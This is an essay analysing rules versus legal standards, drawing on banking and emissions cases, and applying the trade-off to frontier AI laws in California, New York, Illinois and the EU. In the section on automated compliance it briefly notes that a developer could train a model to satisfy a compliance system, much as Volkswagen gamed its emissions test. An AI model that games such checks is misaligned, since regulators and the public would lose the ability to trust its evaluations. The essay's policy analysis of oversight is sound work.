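In September 2007, customers queued to withdraw their savings from Northern Rock, a mortgage bank that had borrowed most of its money from financial markets rather than savers. The government nationalised it in February 2008, and much larger British banks needed rescuing that autumn. In March 2009, Hector Sants, chief executive of the Financial Services Authority (FSA), said that an approach based on principles could not work with people who had no principles. The FSA promised to supervise firms more intrusively,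 testing their business plans as well as checking that they had systems for managing risk.

Critics of principles-based regulation could point out that a bank told only to keep "adequate" resources will tend to judge its own resources adequate, as Korobkin's account of self-serving bias would suggest. But three facts make it doubtful that the form of the law was the main problem.

First, the FSA had not supervised Northern Rock closely enough to apply either rules or standards well. Its internal review, published in 2008, found high turnover among the staff supervising the bank and too little oversight by their managers. Hardly anyone had asked whether the bank's funding was adequate.

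Second, the most important requirements on banks were already detailed. The international rules on bank capital, Basel II, ran to hundreds of pages. In June 2007 the FSA approved Northern Rock's use of its own risk models under these rules. The bank calculated that it needed less capital and announced a higher dividend, weeks before it ran out of money. The capital rules measured the risk that borrowers would not repay their mortgages, but the bank failed because markets stopped lending to it.

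Third, banks also failed in the United States, where financial law was generally more detailed. This suggests that more detailed rules alone would not have protected Britain, though the comparison is rough because American and British banks held many of the same investments and faced the same panic.

After the crisis, the principles proved useful as a backstop to the rules. British banks had sold millions of policies that were supposed to cover loan repayments if the borrower fell ill or lost a job, often to people who could never have claimed. In 2010 the FSA told the banks to review past sales against its principles as well as its specific rules. The banks went to court, arguing that a firm that had followed the specific rules on selling insurance should not have to pay compensation for breaching a general principle. The High Court rejected this argument in 2011, and the banks eventually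 paid customers about £38 billion. However, the principles had not stopped the banks from selling the policies, and the banks could reasonably complain that they learned what fairness required only years later.

Britain kept the principles when it replaced the FSA with two new regulators in 2013. In 2023 one of them, the Financial Conduct Authority, added a principle requiring firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and published extensive guidance along with it.

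### How closely these industries resemble frontier AI

The table compares the five cases with frontier AI on four points that affect whether a rule or a standard works better.

| Case | Regulated parties | How often the conduct recurs | How visible the harm is | What the regulator knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing homes | Thousands of homes | Daily | Fairly visible to an inspector who looks | A lot, since many inspectors are nurses |
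| Montana | Hundreds of thousands of drivers | Constantly | Crashes are obvious | A lot, through highway engineers |
| Car emissions | A few dozen manufacturers | New models every year, millions of cars | Invisible without instruments | A lot about testing, little about each car's software |
| Nuclear power | A few dozen operators | Continuous operation, rare new designs | Disasters are obvious but very rare | A lot from the start |
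| UK finance | A few large banks, thousands of smaller firms | Constantly | Often hidden until a crisis | Less than the large banks |
| Frontier AI | A handful of developers | Several releases a year for each developer | Some misuse is visible, dangerous capabilities often are not | Less than the developers |

Montana's case is the least similar to frontier AI, because its law had to guide huge numbers of people who could not take advice. The nursing-home evidence is relevant mostly to how auditors and inspectors would check AI companies. An AI auditor would have far fewer companies to visit than a nursing-home inspector and could spend weeks on each, so a list of 40 required tests would probably not cause the same confusion as 500 rules checked in a few days.

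Large British banks are the closest match to frontier AI developers, because they were few, well advised and better informed than their supervisor. Neither the principles nor the detailed capital rules governing them worked well while the supervisor paid little attention. This is a reason to spend money on people who can examine developers' work, whether the law uses rules or standards.

Car emissions testing is the best guide to what could happen to a required AI safety test, since a developer could pass the test while the danger remained hidden. But cars are easier for outsiders to test than AI. The researchers in West Virginia could drive a Volkswagen with measuring equipment on board without the company's permission. Outsiders can test a released AI model in a similar way, but they need the developer's agreement or a legal right of access to test one that the developer is still using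 only internally.

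## How experts have applied the trade-off to AI safety practices

Schuett and colleagues examined nine safety practices one by one and, on that basis, advised starting with general principles and adding rules over time. Their chapter, written in 2024 and revised in August 2025, separates the question of how precise a duty can sensibly be from the question of who should make it precise. They use "principle" to mean a standard in the legal sense.

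### Eight questions about precision

In their account, detail can enter the law at three levels: a statute passed by a legislature, regulations issued under it by an agency, and technical standards published by a body such as ISO or NIST. Each level is more specific than the one above, so even a regime full of rules may start from a fairly general statute, but its regulations are already specific. In a regime built on standards, the regulations stay general too, and the technical standards add only a little detail.

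Technical standards are voluntary, but they can still have legal force. In the EU, a company that follows a standard from an officially appointed body is presumed to have complied with the law (a "presumption of conformity").

Four questions set an upper limit on how specific a duty should be:

- How well do people understand the risks?
- Is it clear what conduct would reduce them?
- How much does legal certainty matter compared with the law's other aims?
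- How well do the companies' incentives fit the law's purpose?

Four more help to decide whether the legislature, the agency or a standards body should fill in the detail:

- How much does each of them know?
- How often will the text need updating, and how hard is it to update?
- How well do their own incentives fit the law's purpose?
- Can the legislature or agency supervise the body it delegates to?

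An industry-dominated standards body, for instance, may care more about keeping compliance cheap than about preventing harm to the public. It may also be slow to update its texts if many parties have to agree.

Kaplow's formulas assume that a lawmaker can discover the right content in advance, and the first two questions test that assumption. Frequency, which matters most in those formulas, appears only as a follow-up question. This makes sense when nobody knows the right answer, because a wrong answer does more damage the more often it is applied. Where the answer is fairly clear, as with a form for reporting incidents, it is more useful to ask whether enough similar cases will arise to justify the effort of drafting a rule.

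The question about incentives is harder to apply. A company whose interests differ from the public's will interpret a standard in its own favour, but it will also look for loopholes in a rule. Schuett and colleagues concede that they can't tell whether this favours rules or standards for frontier AI, and conclude that regulators need to watch developers closely.

### Verdicts on nine practices

The nine practices come from a list that the UK government published before its AI Safety Summit in 2023. The list includes red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses, and capability-scaling policies, which are a type of frontier AI framework. These policies state which dangerous abilities would require extra safeguards, how the developer will test for those abilities and what the safeguards are. They also commit the developer to pause if it can't put the safeguards in place.

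| Practice | How specific for now | Main reason | Who should add detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability-scaling policies | Abstract | Experts disagree about which safeguards suit which abilities | Developers, under a regulator's supervision |
| Model evaluations and red-teaming | Abstract | Methods are new, and the best ones differ between models | Developers |
| Reporting and information-sharing | Specific | Governments know roughly what to ask for, and companies have reasons to withhold it | Regulators |
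| Security, including model weights | In the middle | Controls depend on technical details, but security agencies have relevant knowledge | Regulators and standards bodies, with national security experts |
| Channels for reporting vulnerabilities | Fairly specific for software flaws, looser for flaws in models | Software companies have long run such schemes, but nobody may know how to fix a model | Regulators for software, standards bodies and companies for models |
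| Identifying AI-generated material | Fairly specific | Standards bodies can adapt existing specifications | Standards bodies, drawing on companies' expertise |
| Research on AI risks | Fairly abstract | Researchers disagree about priorities | Government institutes for broad areas, researchers for methods |
| Preventing and monitoring misuse | Abstract | The most effective techniques keep changing | Standards bodies for objectives, developers for methods |
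| Controls and audits of training data | Abstract | Researchers don't yet know all the dangers a dataset can create | Standards bodies for general recommendations only |

Schuett and colleagues call their framework a coarse tool and are unsure about the exact position of many of these practices.

The chapter's verdict on evaluations depends mainly on the difficulty of elicitation, which means getting a model to show everything it can do. A model may fail a question about pathogens when a tester asks it plainly, but answer it after further training or with access to other software. The most effective techniques vary between models, and the developer's staff usually know them best. If a law fixed the test prompts in advance, a regulator might declare a dangerous model harmless. The chapter therefore advises against detail even in technical standards, including the guidance that a 2023 executive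 order, since revoked, asked NIST to write.

This is a good argument against prescribing prompts, but not against every precise testing duty. A statute could specify which dangers a developer must test for, require an independent tester and set a minimum number of expert hours, while leaving the choice of techniques to the testers. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a slightly more specific version of the duty could name the types of capability, involve third parties and require the results to inform the release decision.

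Precise rules are more workable for reporting than for capability-scaling policies, although developers' incentives are no better in reporting. Companies want to protect their trade secrets, so they would probably read a vague reporting duty narrowly. Regulators know what to ask, so they can counter this with precise questions. They can't be as precise about capability-scaling policies until somebody works out what an adequate policy contains. The chapter suggests that, until then, legislation could be at least as specific as the commitments that 16 AI companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

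The eight questions do not cover what it would cost developers to correct a mistake later, which could change the conclusion about security. Kotowski and colleagues' model suggests that expensive retrofitting is a reason to write some physical security requirements earlier, even if they turn out to be slightly wrong. Software controls are easier to change, so the middle position seems right for them.

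### Seven assumptions, two years later

The chapter makes three recommendations for the early years of regulation. Lawmakers should require developers to follow general principles, such as reducing risks to an acceptable level. Regulators and independent third parties should closely oversee how developers apply these principles, perhaps by requiring a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough) before each release, or even by stationing officials in developers' offices. Governments should urgently build up regulators' expertise.

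This advice depends on seven assumptions, and Schuett and colleagues accept that a more rule-heavy approach might be better if any of them is wrong. One is that risks are poorly understood and change rapidly, which still looks sound. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) lists concerns about cyber offence, biological misuse and autonomy, and reports early signs that AI is speeding up its own development. But some risks are now easier to study because they have led to real events. Rocco mentions AI cyber incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in *Americans for Responsible Innovation Releases Framework for Federal AI Governance*.

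The assumption that safety practices are immature is now only partly true. Three American states require frontier AI frameworks, and the EU's Code of Practice describes what a developer's safety process should contain. Lawmakers can therefore write a rule that requires a framework and lists the topics it must cover. They are much less able to specify what result a model must achieve. In January 2026, O'Keefe and Frazier noted in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* that assessing whether a model would help a novice engineer a pathogen still relied heavily on manual work by experts. A pass mark for such an assessment would be hard to apply consistently.

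Three of the assumptions concern developers: they are best placed to invent new safety practices, their incentives differ from the public's, and they can cope with legal uncertainty. Even Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants much stricter law, agrees with the first, accepting that the deep technical expertise is inside the companies. It supports the second more forcefully, saying in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that each of the three leading developers has retreated from its own safety commitments or worked around them in the past two years. That count deserves some caution, because the group campaigns for binding standards and describes some of the conduct only as alleged. But if the count is even roughly right, a company that has the expertise won't necessarily use it.

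The three leading developers can afford lawyers to help them handle legal uncertainty, but all three had published proposals for federal legislation by the summer of 2026, which suggests that they want to know what the law will be. Wealth also doesn't ensure that a company behaves well under uncertainty. Calfee and Craswell's model predicts that even a rich company will take too little care when courts' views vary widely.

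Schuett and colleagues' remaining two assumptions, that regulators have limited expertise and limited access to information, are the ones most affected by changes in 2026. In May, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit of NIST, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on national security testing, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) cited in a letter to the White House. In June, President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to submit frontier models for a 30-day review, according to Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The administration also effectively restricted the deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models that month and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily, which Americans for Responsible Innovation calls a de facto licensing scheme.

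Federal officials can therefore examine some models before the public does, which weakens the assumption about information. It is harder to tell whether they have the expertise to use this access well, because the government had not published its framework for the reviews by early September. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked the president in a letter that month to release it. Secrecy also keeps developers from learning what officials expect, much as unexplained decisions did to applicants for bank charters. State regulators have less access than federal ones. California, for example, receives summaries of risk assessments, which reveal much less than access to the model would.

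The last assumption is that regulators can judge whether a company's practices are adequate more easily than they can write detailed rules. This is plausible, since finding a flaw in a plan is often easier than writing the plan. But Britain's FSA approved Northern Rock's risk models shortly before the bank failed, so a regulator with too few capable staff can also be unable to judge a company's analysis. The chapter's second recommendation therefore depends on its third. If a government requires developers to meet a general standard but never hires people who can question a safety case, the developers will in practice decide what the standard means.

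Another argument for standards applies where regulators are weak. Almendares and Gilbert (2021), in *Enforcement and Learning Under Rules and Standards*, studied what companies learn when a state doesn't enforce its laws. If a developer misses a 72-hour reporting deadline and nothing happens, other developers can see that the regulator is unable or unwilling to act. They can't be sure of this when a developer goes unpunished for thin testing, because the regulator may have found the tests adequate, so some will keep complying. This effect is probably modest in frontier AI, where a few companies talk to the same officials regularly and can guess how busy the officials are.

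### Demands for binding minimum requirements

According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, no existing law or current proposal requires that a developer's safety practices adequately address the risks. A developer must publish a framework and follow it, but the framework can be weak. The group sets out six minimum conditions for any federal law:

- Developers don't set the safety standards alone.
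- The standards are mandatory, and a government agency has the final say on them and can impose penalties.
- Models pass substantive tests before release, and evaluation continues afterwards.
- A clear procedure exists for restricting or pausing a model in the most serious cases.
- Someone independent verifies compliance. The government does this at first, since no private market for such checks exists yet.
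- Federal law displaces state law only narrowly.

The group calls its approach to deployment "rules-based", but by this it mostly means that a fair and defined process should replace officials' unexplained decisions. The criterion for stopping a model, whether it poses "substantial risks to public safety", is a standard, as is the requirement that safeguards be "adequate". A law could satisfy most of the six conditions without naming any tests.

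The group therefore disagrees with Schuett and colleagues less than the labels suggest. One of Schuett and colleagues' examples of a principle, a binding duty to reduce risks to an acceptable level, would supply much of what the group finds missing. Both also want independent checks. The group wants precision sooner, however, and argues that principles alone seldom make useful legislative text. Its detailed blueprint, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), proposes that the federal government set binding standards for each developer's framework and develop them iteratively from the best industry practice.

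Repeated cycles would address the complaint that rules become obsolete, if the agency keeps to the schedule. They would also strengthen each developer's incentive to keep its practices modest. An agency could reduce this problem by drawing on outside researchers as well as developers.

How to treat companies that comply is a harder choice. The group says that following the federal standards should not create a safe harbour or a presumption against liability under other laws. This keeps the courts as a backstop, a role the FSA's general principles played in Britain. But a developer could then pass every federal test and still not know whether a court would call it careless, so the standards would be less useful for planning. A rebuttable presumption, which an injured person could overcome with evidence that the developer knew of a danger the tests missed, would keep some of the backstop and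 some of the predictability.

Fortune's *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026) describes several bipartisan proposals in Congress for federal oversight, including the FRONTIER Act.

### The case for waiting

Some economists think that even a modest set of AI-specific rules would come too early. The International Center for Law & Economics' *ICLE Comments to OSTP on AI Regulatory Reform*, a submission to the White House science office, recommends relying on existing laws against fraud, discrimination and unsafe products while agencies gather evidence. Its main argument is that waiting has an "option value", because a legislature that waits can write a better rule later, or none, instead of committing itself now to a rule based on guesses.

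The earlier testing example, with the same invented figures, illustrates this. Suppose the tests the legislature has in mind have an even chance of working. If they work, specifying them now costs $20 million and saves $61.2 million over three years, a gain of $41.2 million. If they don't, they cost developers $3.6 million more in the first year than the rule saves, and the legislature repeals them. With the $20 million spent on specifying them, the total loss is $23.6 million. On average, acting now gains $8.8 million. If the legislature instead waits a year to learn whether the tests work, it will enact them only if they do, and gain $20.8 million over the remaining two years. Since the chance of that is even, waiting gains $10.4 million on average, $1.6 million more than acting now.

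This leaves out any accidents that good tests would prevent during the year of waiting. If the tests would prevent more than $3.2 million of expected harm, acting now is better. Reducing the chance of a $100 billion catastrophe by one in ten thousand would be worth $10 million. Option value is a sound reason to delay when mistakes in the law are hard to undo and accidents are not, but for the severe risks that frontier AI laws address, both are hard to undo.

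The International Center for Law & Economics offers commercial spaceflight as a precedent. In 2004 Congress barred the Federal Aviation Administration from regulating the safety of people aboard private spacecraft unless a serious incident occurred. Companies had to warn passengers of the risks in writing and obtain their consent. The agency still licensed every launch and protected the general public. A large private space industry grew under this law, although the law was not the only cause.

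The precedent supports less delay for AI than it first appears to. Congress postponed only the safety rules protecting passengers who had accepted the danger, whereas the victims of an AI-assisted attack would not have accepted it. Congress has also extended the ban on those rules several times, most recently to 2028, so a learning period can last much longer than planned. However, the law required companies to disclose information from the start, which fits the view that reporting duties can come first.

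Two examples in the submission show the problems that badly fitting rules cause. American car safety rules were written for cars with human drivers, and one requires brakes that a foot can operate. General Motors applied in January 2018 for an exemption for a self-driving car. The regulator took 15 months to ask for public comment, and the company withdrew the request in 2020 before the regulator had made a decision. Regulators of medical devices had a similar problem with software that keeps learning, because a significant change to an approved device normally needs a new review. They now let manufacturers describe in advance the changes they plan and how they will check them. A frontier AI framework could handle model updates in much the same way.

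The submission also argues that AI is too varied for any single framework, since it ranges from factory quality control to language models. This objection is strong against a statute on AI in general, but weak against one that covers a handful of companies building similar general-purpose models.

### If AI makes law cheaper

AI may also change the costs of drafting, advice and enforcement. In Kaplow's model, when every company takes advice, a rule is worth writing if its extra drafting cost (*k*) is less than its total savings on advice (*c*) and enforcement (*e*). If AI reduced all three by the same proportion, the choice would not change, so the result depends on which cost falls most. The table applies a 90% fall to the earlier example, in which 180 release decisions are alike.

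| What becomes 90% cheaper | Cost of writing the rule | Savings from the rule | Decisions needed to justify the rule | Cheaper form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $20m | $61.2m | 59 | Rule |
| Writing rules (*k*) | $2m | $61.2m | 6 | Rule |
| Advice (*c*) | $20m | $12.6m | 286 | Standard |
| Advice and enforcement (*c* and *e*) | $20m | $6.12m | 589 | Standard |
| All three | $2m | $6.12m | 59 | Rule |

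Casey and Niblett (2015), in *The Death of Rules and Standards*, expect that lawmakers will no longer need to choose between rules and standards. Lawmakers would enact a goal, and machines would translate it into a vast catalogue of simple commands, which they call micro-directives, for every situation. For example, a driver with worn tyres might be given a limit of 48 miles per hour on a particular bend in the rain. Schneier on Security's *AI Microdirectives Could Soon Be Used for Law Enforcement* (2023) links the idea to automated enforcement, which would extend to many more kinds of law.

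A micro-directive is still a rule, though a very detailed one, because its content exists before the driver acts. It costs almost nothing to write or look up, so the forecast is effectively that *k* will fall steeply, with cheap enforcement as a further benefit. Micro-directives could suit road traffic, where a machine could learn which speeds are dangerous from millions of trips and thousands of crashes. Frontier AI has perhaps a few dozen major releases a year and, so far, no catastrophes to learn from. The machine would also need a precise statement of the goal, and an error in that statement would affect every micro-directive.

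Even simple rules can change when somebody turns them into software. In a 2023 paper on AI and legal standards, Nay cites an experiment in which 52 programmers each automated the enforcement of speed limits. Their programs issued significantly different numbers and types of citation from the same driving data.

Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion to Casey and Niblett's. It argues that better computer search and prediction help standards most, because the main disadvantage of a standard is that people can't be sure how courts will apply it. In Kaplow's terms, *c* falls but *k* does not, as in the third row of the table.

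*Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (Nay, 2023) provides early evidence that models can learn standards. Nay was mainly interested in how to instruct AI systems, and the paper argues that the usual costs of standards are reversed for them. Training a model to understand a standard is expensive, but the model can then apply it cheaply to situations that rule-writers did not foresee. Nay tested this with just over 500 American court opinions on fiduciary duty, the obligation of people such as investment advisers to act in their clients' interests. OpenAI models read what somebody had done and predicted whether the court approved. A small model from 2020 was right 27% of the time, and two models from 2022 were right 73% and 78% of the time. Always giving the same answer would score about 50%.

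These figures are rough because the model that scored 78% had also extracted the facts and the correct answers from the opinions, and paralegals had not yet checked its work. They are also old, and newer models have done far better on legal tests, such as Posner and Saran's. A shortage of rulings to learn from is now a bigger obstacle than the models' ability. A model can learn what courts expect of investment advisers because courts have ruled on thousands of them, but no comparable body of rulings exists on what counts as adequate testing of a frontier model. AI will therefore probably reduce *c* first in old fields of law, and in AI safety only after regulators or courts have published many reasoned decisions.

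O'Keefe and Frazier, who generally place themselves on opposite sides of the debate about regulating AI, expect AI agents to lower the cost of complying by running safety tests, monitoring for incidents, tracking legal changes and writing required reports. Other tasks would stay expensive, because a software agent can't guard a data centre, replace human testers where a law requires them, or shorten a six-month waiting period.

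Some of these tasks are part of *c*, such as working out what a new law means for a company's procedures. But most of the savings fall outside Kaplow's three costs, because a developer has to run tests and write reports under both rules and standards. These savings can still favour rules by making a rule's mistakes cheaper. In the earlier example, badly chosen tests cost an average of $0.4 million per release, more than the $0.34 million that the rule saved. If AI cut the cost of those tests by 90%, the average would fall to $0.04 million and the rule would be worth having even with that flaw, though cheaper tests would not address any danger that they miss.

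O'Keefe and Frazier's most original proposal is an "automatability trigger", under which a law takes effect only once AI can do most of the work of complying. They sketch an example, with placeholder figures, that would ban exporting the weights of models that make a novice 50% more likely to succeed in engineering a pathogen. The ban would start one month after the US Secretary of Commerce found that an automated test for such models existed. The test would have to be available to every company covered, cost no more than $10,000 per model, and wrongly flag or wrongly clear no more than 1% of models.

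This wait ends when a stated condition is met, unlike the repeatedly extended ban on spaceflight rules. O'Keefe and Frazier admit that the dangerous models might arrive before the test does. A legislature could cover the interval with a general duty of care. O'Keefe and Frazier also point out that somebody could misuse the test to train a model that is good at designing pathogens. And if dangerous models were as rare as one in a hundred, a test with a 1% error rate would flag about as many harmless models as dangerous ones, so a person would still have to review each flagged model.

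O'Keefe and Frazier also suggest rewarding companies that properly use an approved compliance system. These companies might face fewer inspections or be presumed compliant unless shown otherwise. The statute could even treat use of the system as conclusive proof of reasonable care against claims of negligence. Any of these rewards would lower both *c* and *e* under a standard, because developers would know in advance what was likely to be enough and courts would have less to decide. But the standard would then work much like a rule and share a rule's weaknesses. A developer could feed the system incomplete information or train a model to satisfy it, much as Volkswagen gamed its emissions test. They would deny protection to companies that mislead the system, but a regulator would first have to detect the deception.

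Regulators could also use AI. O'Keefe and Frazier imagine systems that draft many versions of a proposed rule and analyse the responses to each, which would reduce *k*. Other systems could answer a developer's question about a planned release almost at once, without showing the developer's business secrets to human officials unless a dispute arose. That would reduce *c*, but only if the developer could rely on the answer. An agency that let its system give binding answers would be deciding what the standard required for each release before the developer acted.

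## What legislators chose in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union

California's legislature first tried a general duty of care. SB 1047, which it passed in August 2024, would have required developers of the largest and most expensive models to "take reasonable care" to prevent critical harms, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. It would also have prohibited releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing such harm (AGORA, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024). Both provisions were standards, but the bill also contained rules, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, a yearly outside audit and a requirement that developers be able to shut a model down.

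The drafters tried to make the standard easier to apply. A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have considered the quality of the developer's written safety protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how the developer compared with others making similarly powerful models, and how rigorously it investigated the risks. These considerations were "relevant but not conclusive", and the bill did not specify how much weight each should carry. Diver and the Montana Supreme Court found the same defect in other lists of factors. A state agency would also have issued annual guidance, including more specific requirements under the general duties.

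Opponents still thought the bill too vague. In the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), a coalition of business groups asked whether releasing a model could ever be reasonable if the developer could not completely rule out someone later using it to cause a critical harm. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) describes a letter in which more than 130 startup founders complained of "vague language". Critics also told legislators that developers would not know how to comply, according to Fortune (2024).

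The coalition's question is fairly easy to answer in principle, because negligence law doesn't require anyone to eliminate all risk, and the bill prohibited only unreasonable risk. It is harder to know how much remaining risk a court would accept. An earlier version of the bill had required "reasonable assurance" rather than reasonable care. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* argues that the change probably made the bill less rigorous but more predictable, since courts have applied reasonable care for hundreds of years. Those precedents explain the phrase well, but they give little guidance on how long a developer should test a model for biological risks.

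Anthropic had almost the opposite complaint. In a July 2024 letter, it asked the legislature to replace "prescriptive pre-harm enforcement" with a law that deterred carelessness. After amendments, Anthropic (2024) approved of letting courts consider a developer's protocol when assessing liability, but it remained worried about prescriptive guidance from the state. That guidance was the part of the bill most likely to reduce the vagueness that other companies feared. A developer should want such guidance if it mainly wants to know what is lawful, but it will prefer to defend its decisions in court if it trusts its own judgement more than an agency's.

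The veto is poor evidence that vagueness defeated the bill. Newsom (2024) objected in the veto message that the bill covered models based on their cost and computing power, and applied "stringent standards" to even basic uses of a large model. He wanted consequences for bad actors to be "clear and enforceable", which is easier with rules, but also a framework that could keep pace with the technology, which is easier with standards.

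### Which duties became rules

California enacted SB 53 a year later, dropping the general duty of care. Anthropic endorsed the bill, contrasting its disclosure requirements with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the earlier attempt. New York and Illinois then adopted much of the same text. The table compares the three state laws with the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk.

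| Duty | California | New York | Illinois | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Describe "how" the developer "approaches" ten topics | Describe "in detail how" it "handles" the same topics | California's wording | None in the Act, but the code of practice requires one |
| Testing | Whatever the framework promises | Whatever the framework promises | Whatever the framework promises | Evaluation "reflecting the state of the art" |
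| Security of weights | Whatever the framework promises | Whatever the framework promises | Whatever the framework promises | An "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" |
| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m for each later violation | $1m, then $3m for each later violation | €15m or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

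The state laws are precise about documents and deadlines. For example, the report that accompanies a new model must give its release date, languages and intended uses, and anyone can check whether it does. But none of the three laws names a test, sets a pass mark or prohibits the release of a dangerous model. The EU used standards for the duties to test models and address risks, so a developer that files every document on time can still break the AI Act by testing badly or leaving a serious risk unaddressed.

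This pattern is close to what Schuett and colleagues recommended, with specific duties to report and abstract duties to evaluate. Legislators may have reached it for other reasons, though. Mahoney and Sanchirico's lobbying model would also predict it, because disclosure is among the least burdensome duties a law can impose on a developer.

New York's law changed substantially in bargaining. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones (IAPP, *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*). The governor signed it that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The amendment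 removed the prohibition and cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original amounts.

California's penalties fell even further. For a first violation, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or $50 million for a $500 million training run. SB 53 allows up to $1 million. Under the EU Act, a developer with a worldwide turnover of €30 billion could be fined €900 million.

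Only some of these duties are in force in December 2026. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's act takes effect on 1 January 2027. So does the Illinois act, but its framework and audit duties begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The EU duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. For models that were on the European market before the duties began, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

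### Rules that developers write for themselves

In the three state laws, the legislature supplies a list of topics and the developer supplies the content. The process has four steps:

1. The statute lists ten topics, including how the developer identifies dangerous capabilities, uses outside evaluators and protects unreleased model weights.
2. The developer writes down its approach to each topic and publishes the result.
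3. The published framework binds the developer, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty if it "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework".
4. The developer reviews the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The state therefore pays very little of the promulgation cost. *Trust but Verify*, a 2026 Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own practices, because they have much of the expertise, while government bodies verify their claims. Developers differ, and each can fit its framework to its own models. The advice costs of a standard also nearly disappear, because the developer wrote the text and knows what it meant.

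The drawback is that each developer has to work out its own testing procedures. If good procedures cost $5 million to develop, ten developers would spend $50 million in total, while a single agency would spend $5 million. The extra cost was probably much smaller in California, where the legislature found that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily. SB 53 therefore mostly made existing promises enforceable. AEI counts holding developers to their safety commitments among the merits of these laws.

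A more serious problem is that this form of law can reward vague promises. Suppose one developer's framework promises that two outside teams will test every new model for biological risks for at least four weeks. A second developer's framework promises only "appropriate testing, with external input where warranted". Each then releases a model after three weeks of tests by one outside team. This breaks the law for the first developer but probably not for the second, so a cautious lawyer would advise the first to rewrite its framework in vaguer terms.

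SB 1047 discouraged vague protocols in two ways. It required the protocol to be objective and specific enough for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed it, and it made the protocol's quality relevant to whether the developer had taken reasonable care. A developer with a vague protocol would therefore have breached the first requirement and had a weaker case that it had taken reasonable care. SB 53 contains neither provision.

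New York restored some of the pressure by requiring developers to describe their practices "in detail". That phrase is itself a standard, because it leaves open how much detail is enough, but it gives the attorney general grounds to argue that an evasive framework does not comply. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also authorises the office that administers the law to adopt regulations. These could set a minimum level of detail for each topic, so that developers would know what was required before they wrote their frameworks. California's statute grants no comparable general power. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks among the early implementation choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

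Developers also have some reasons to avoid vague frameworks. Business customers and investors may prefer a developer that makes promises they can check, and a precise framework could help a developer show reasonable care in an ordinary negligence case. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice have to write a fairly detailed framework anyway. But these incentives are weaker for companies that don't seek a reputation for safety, and those are the companies for which the law matters most.

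Small penalties make it less risky for developers to make precise promises, but they also make developers less likely to keep them. If a release would earn $10 million a week, a developer that skips the last two weeks of promised testing gains $20 million and risks a penalty of $1 million. The penalty alone is too small to make a large developer keep an expensive promise, though the attorney general might be able to count several violations, and the damage to the company's reputation might cost more than the penalty.

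A developer can also change the promise. Suppose it deletes the four-week commitment on 1 March, releases a model on 10 March and publishes the new framework on 31 March, within the 30 days allowed. An attorney general could argue that the old version still bound the developer on 10 March because it was still on the website. The developer could reply that the statute expressly allows it to publish changes afterwards. The three statutes do not settle this. A legislature could prevent the dispute by requiring that any change that weakens a framework be published some weeks before it takes effect.

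### General duties with a voluntary code

The EU put general duties in the law and had a code of practice written to supply the detail. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers to evaluate their models, mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models. Article 56 provides for codes of practice that explain how to comply. The Commission published the current code in July 2025, and in August the Commission and the member states' AI Board judged it adequate.

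The code's safety chapter turns some of the Act's standards into rules. Signatories must always assess the risks of loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must normally have independent evaluators examine a model, but there are exceptions, such as when the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. The code lets each developer decide in its own framework how much risk is acceptable, but the developer must justify the decision. So the EU also relies on frameworks that developers write themselves, but they must give the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy, and the Act's general duties still apply if a framework is too weak.

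A developer that signs the code can better predict how the Commission will regulate it. Article 55 allows the developer to rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, and the Commission says in its guidelines that it will focus its supervision of signatories on whether they follow the code. The Commission can also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. In Kaplow's terms, signing reduces the cost of advice (*c*), because the company can study one document instead of predicting how the Commission will interpret "adequate".

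This is weaker than the presumption of conformity that comes with following an official European technical standard, which a regulator must overcome to find a breach. The code carries no such presumption and states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so it is closer to persuasive guidance than to a safe harbour. If a signatory ran every evaluation in the code and missed a dangerous capability that other researchers knew how to find, it could cite the code as evidence, but the Commission could still conclude that its methods were not "state of the art".

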